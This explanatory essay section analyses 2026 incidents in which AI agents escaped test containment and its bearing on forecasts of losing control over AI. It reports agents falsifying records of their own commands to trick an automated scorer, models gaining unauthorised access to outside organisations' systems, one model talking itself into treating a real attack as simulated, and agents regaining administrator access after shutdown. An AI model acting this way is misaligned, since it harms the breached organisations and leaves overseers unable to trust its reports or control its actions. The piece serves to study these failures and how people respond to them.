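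Hugging Face did better, catching and containing an attack by an autonomous AI agent before it knew whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But the attack had also begun to fade because the agents' runs were ending. Wijk and colleagues found that many had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified. The remaining agents had also found little that would help them trick the scorer.

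The agents experimented with falsifying the records of their own work. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had appeared to run one command while running another. These were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. But the investigators had to rely on the same transcripts, so a system trying to deceive them could start by falsifying those.

### Anthropic's incidents and the British test

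OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems.

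The first case dated from April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day, and told the affected organisations on 27 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

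A deliberate search thus found in two days the incidents that Anthropic had missed for about three months. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Casar's office complained that Anthropic's answers gave no sign that its own systems would ever have caught them.

It is less clear that these were cases of misaligned goals. All three models mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation, and a system that misjudges its surroundings may still be pursuing the right goal. But according to the letter, one of them, Claude Mythos 5, recognised that its next step would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that the environment was not real. Anthropic has since called what happened misalignment, and says its checks before release had not indicated anything so severe.

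The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model did not escape. It was again running without its cyber safeguards.

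### The size of the harm

The damage was tiny compared with Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars. OpenAI's agents copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. No public estimate of the total cost seems to exist. Even if it were 100 million dollars, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would take 10,000 such incidents to reach a trillion.

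Stix and colleagues distinguish a "deviation", which is relatively easy to contain, from a "bounded" loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult to contain. They set the threshold between the two at the level of economic harm that US agencies use to identify national-level events. The July attack would almost certainly count as a deviation.

Even if misaligned AI now causes far less than a trillion dollars of damage a year, it might not take long to reach that level. If the damage were 100 million dollars this year and grew tenfold every year, it would reach a trillion dollars a year in the fifth year. Nobody has evidence for that growth rate, and better security could make the damage shrink. The incidents mainly show that AI agents can now cause unintended harm of this kind, which is more relevant to the high-impact failures step than to what would follow a trillion dollars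 of damage.

They also don't test Soares's claim that AI would pass quickly through the range where it is dangerous but containable. These systems were far below that range when they failed, so he could accept that they failed without changing his mind.

### How people responded

OpenAI's response became much stronger once it knew what had happened. It stopped the tests, rebuilt compromised systems and, on 25 July, halted all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. This is evidence that a company will give up valuable work after a failure, but a company loses less by withdrawing a research prototype than by withdrawing a product that millions of people use.

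This shutdown did not go smoothly, even though conditions were favourable because OpenAI owned the machines and nobody outside was protecting the agents. By 23 July staff had reported that everything running on that family of models was off, but they then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. On 19 July, agents using a different model had also regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

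*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing an incident from removing the threat behind it. If people relax containment before removing the threat, they return to where they started. Something like this happened in early July, when OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, resumed testing after two days, and lost containment again the next day. The people in charge of its response had not understood why the message board mattered.

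Correcting a system that had spread would also be far more disruptive. OpenAI only had to cancel some tests, but for the worst cases Gruetzemacher considers shutting down networks, power and production, which would itself do catastrophic damage. Leaders might hesitate to order that until they were sure of the danger.

Both companies also paused some of their testing. OpenAI kept the test behind the July attack disabled and did not let lower-risk cybersecurity tests resume automatically, while Anthropic had suspended all of its cybersecurity tests. Each company decided for itself, and a pause by one developer does not bind its rivals.

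Anthropic decided to resume testing after about five weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company set new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. The company has also added tests for this kind of behaviour. But Anthropic warns that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult, and that monitoring gets harder to improve as models advance.

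Outside audits are a newer and so far limited check. Wijk and his two colleagues had six days at OpenAI and read over a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit did not include OpenAI's planned fixes. METR, where two of them work, wants broader investigations to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. That may be fast enough for a contained incident, but not for one that is still spreading.

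California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, already included loss of control among the safety incidents that leading developers should identify, respond to and report, as Stix and colleagues note. A duty to report helps only if the developer knows what has happened, and Anthropic did not know about its first incident for three months. A law would do more to help correct problems if it also led developers to search their records routinely, rather than waiting for a rival's disclosure to prompt them.

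### Whether this makes correction look easier or harder

There is a reasonable case for optimism. The failures came while the harm was small. Hugging Face caught its intruders, and OpenAI publicly disclosed the link a day after finding it. That disclosure led Anthropic to find three more cases within days, and outside investigators published their findings about five weeks later. Carlsmith had hoped for this kind of corrective feedback but warned against relying on it.

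The weaknesses were mostly in detection. OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem but underrated them, and Anthropic was not looking. Those are ordinary mistakes that companies can fix. But the agents made little effort to hide from people, and a system that tried to hide might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The estimates also concern stronger systems than these. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* as finding that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would need to be much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown, among other things. Success against July's agents is therefore weak evidence of success against stronger ones. The slow detection is more troubling, because stronger systems should be harder to detect unless monitoring improves faster than they do.

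An invented example shows how a forecaster might weigh the two sides. She thinks it equally likely that the world is good at correction, in which case disempowerment has a 10 percent chance after a trillion dollars of damage, or bad at it, in which case the chance is 70 percent. Her figure is 40 percent. She then judges that the slow detection was twice as likely in a world that is bad at correction. That raises the weight on the bad world to two-thirds:

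(2/3) × 0.70 + (1/3) × 0.10 = 0.50, or 50 percent

But she also thinks the strong response afterwards was one and a half times as likely in a world that is good at correction. Together, these two judgments put the odds on the bad world at 4 to 3 and her figure at about 44 percent. Someone who gave the response more weight than the delay would end below 40 percent. The incidents justify a large change only for a forecaster who thought one of these events was very unlikely.

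### Revised figures and verbal grades

None of the people or panels cited in earlier sections is known to have published a new estimate because of these events. The largest surveys ended before the events happened. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's most recent panel finished in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

One of the outside investigators wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than 50 percent of the way to a full AI takeover. This figure describes the distance to a takeover, not its probability. The investigator also doubted that such a clear warning would come again before it was too late, since later systems could cover their tracks. A sceptical reader replied that most of the ways an AI might take over would still be out of reach in six months.

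Developers' risk reports are hard to compare with the estimates because they grade the danger in words. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk grade from "very low" to "low" for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's report, which is 186 pages long according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), also disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

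The incidents may have had little effect on the change of grade, because the report covers the period to 15 July and Anthropic did not start looking for its own cases until 23 July. "Low" also describes the overall danger from misaligned models, so it takes into account the chance that nothing goes badly wrong. A company could honestly give that grade while believing that people would probably lose control if misaligned AI did a trillion dollars of damage.
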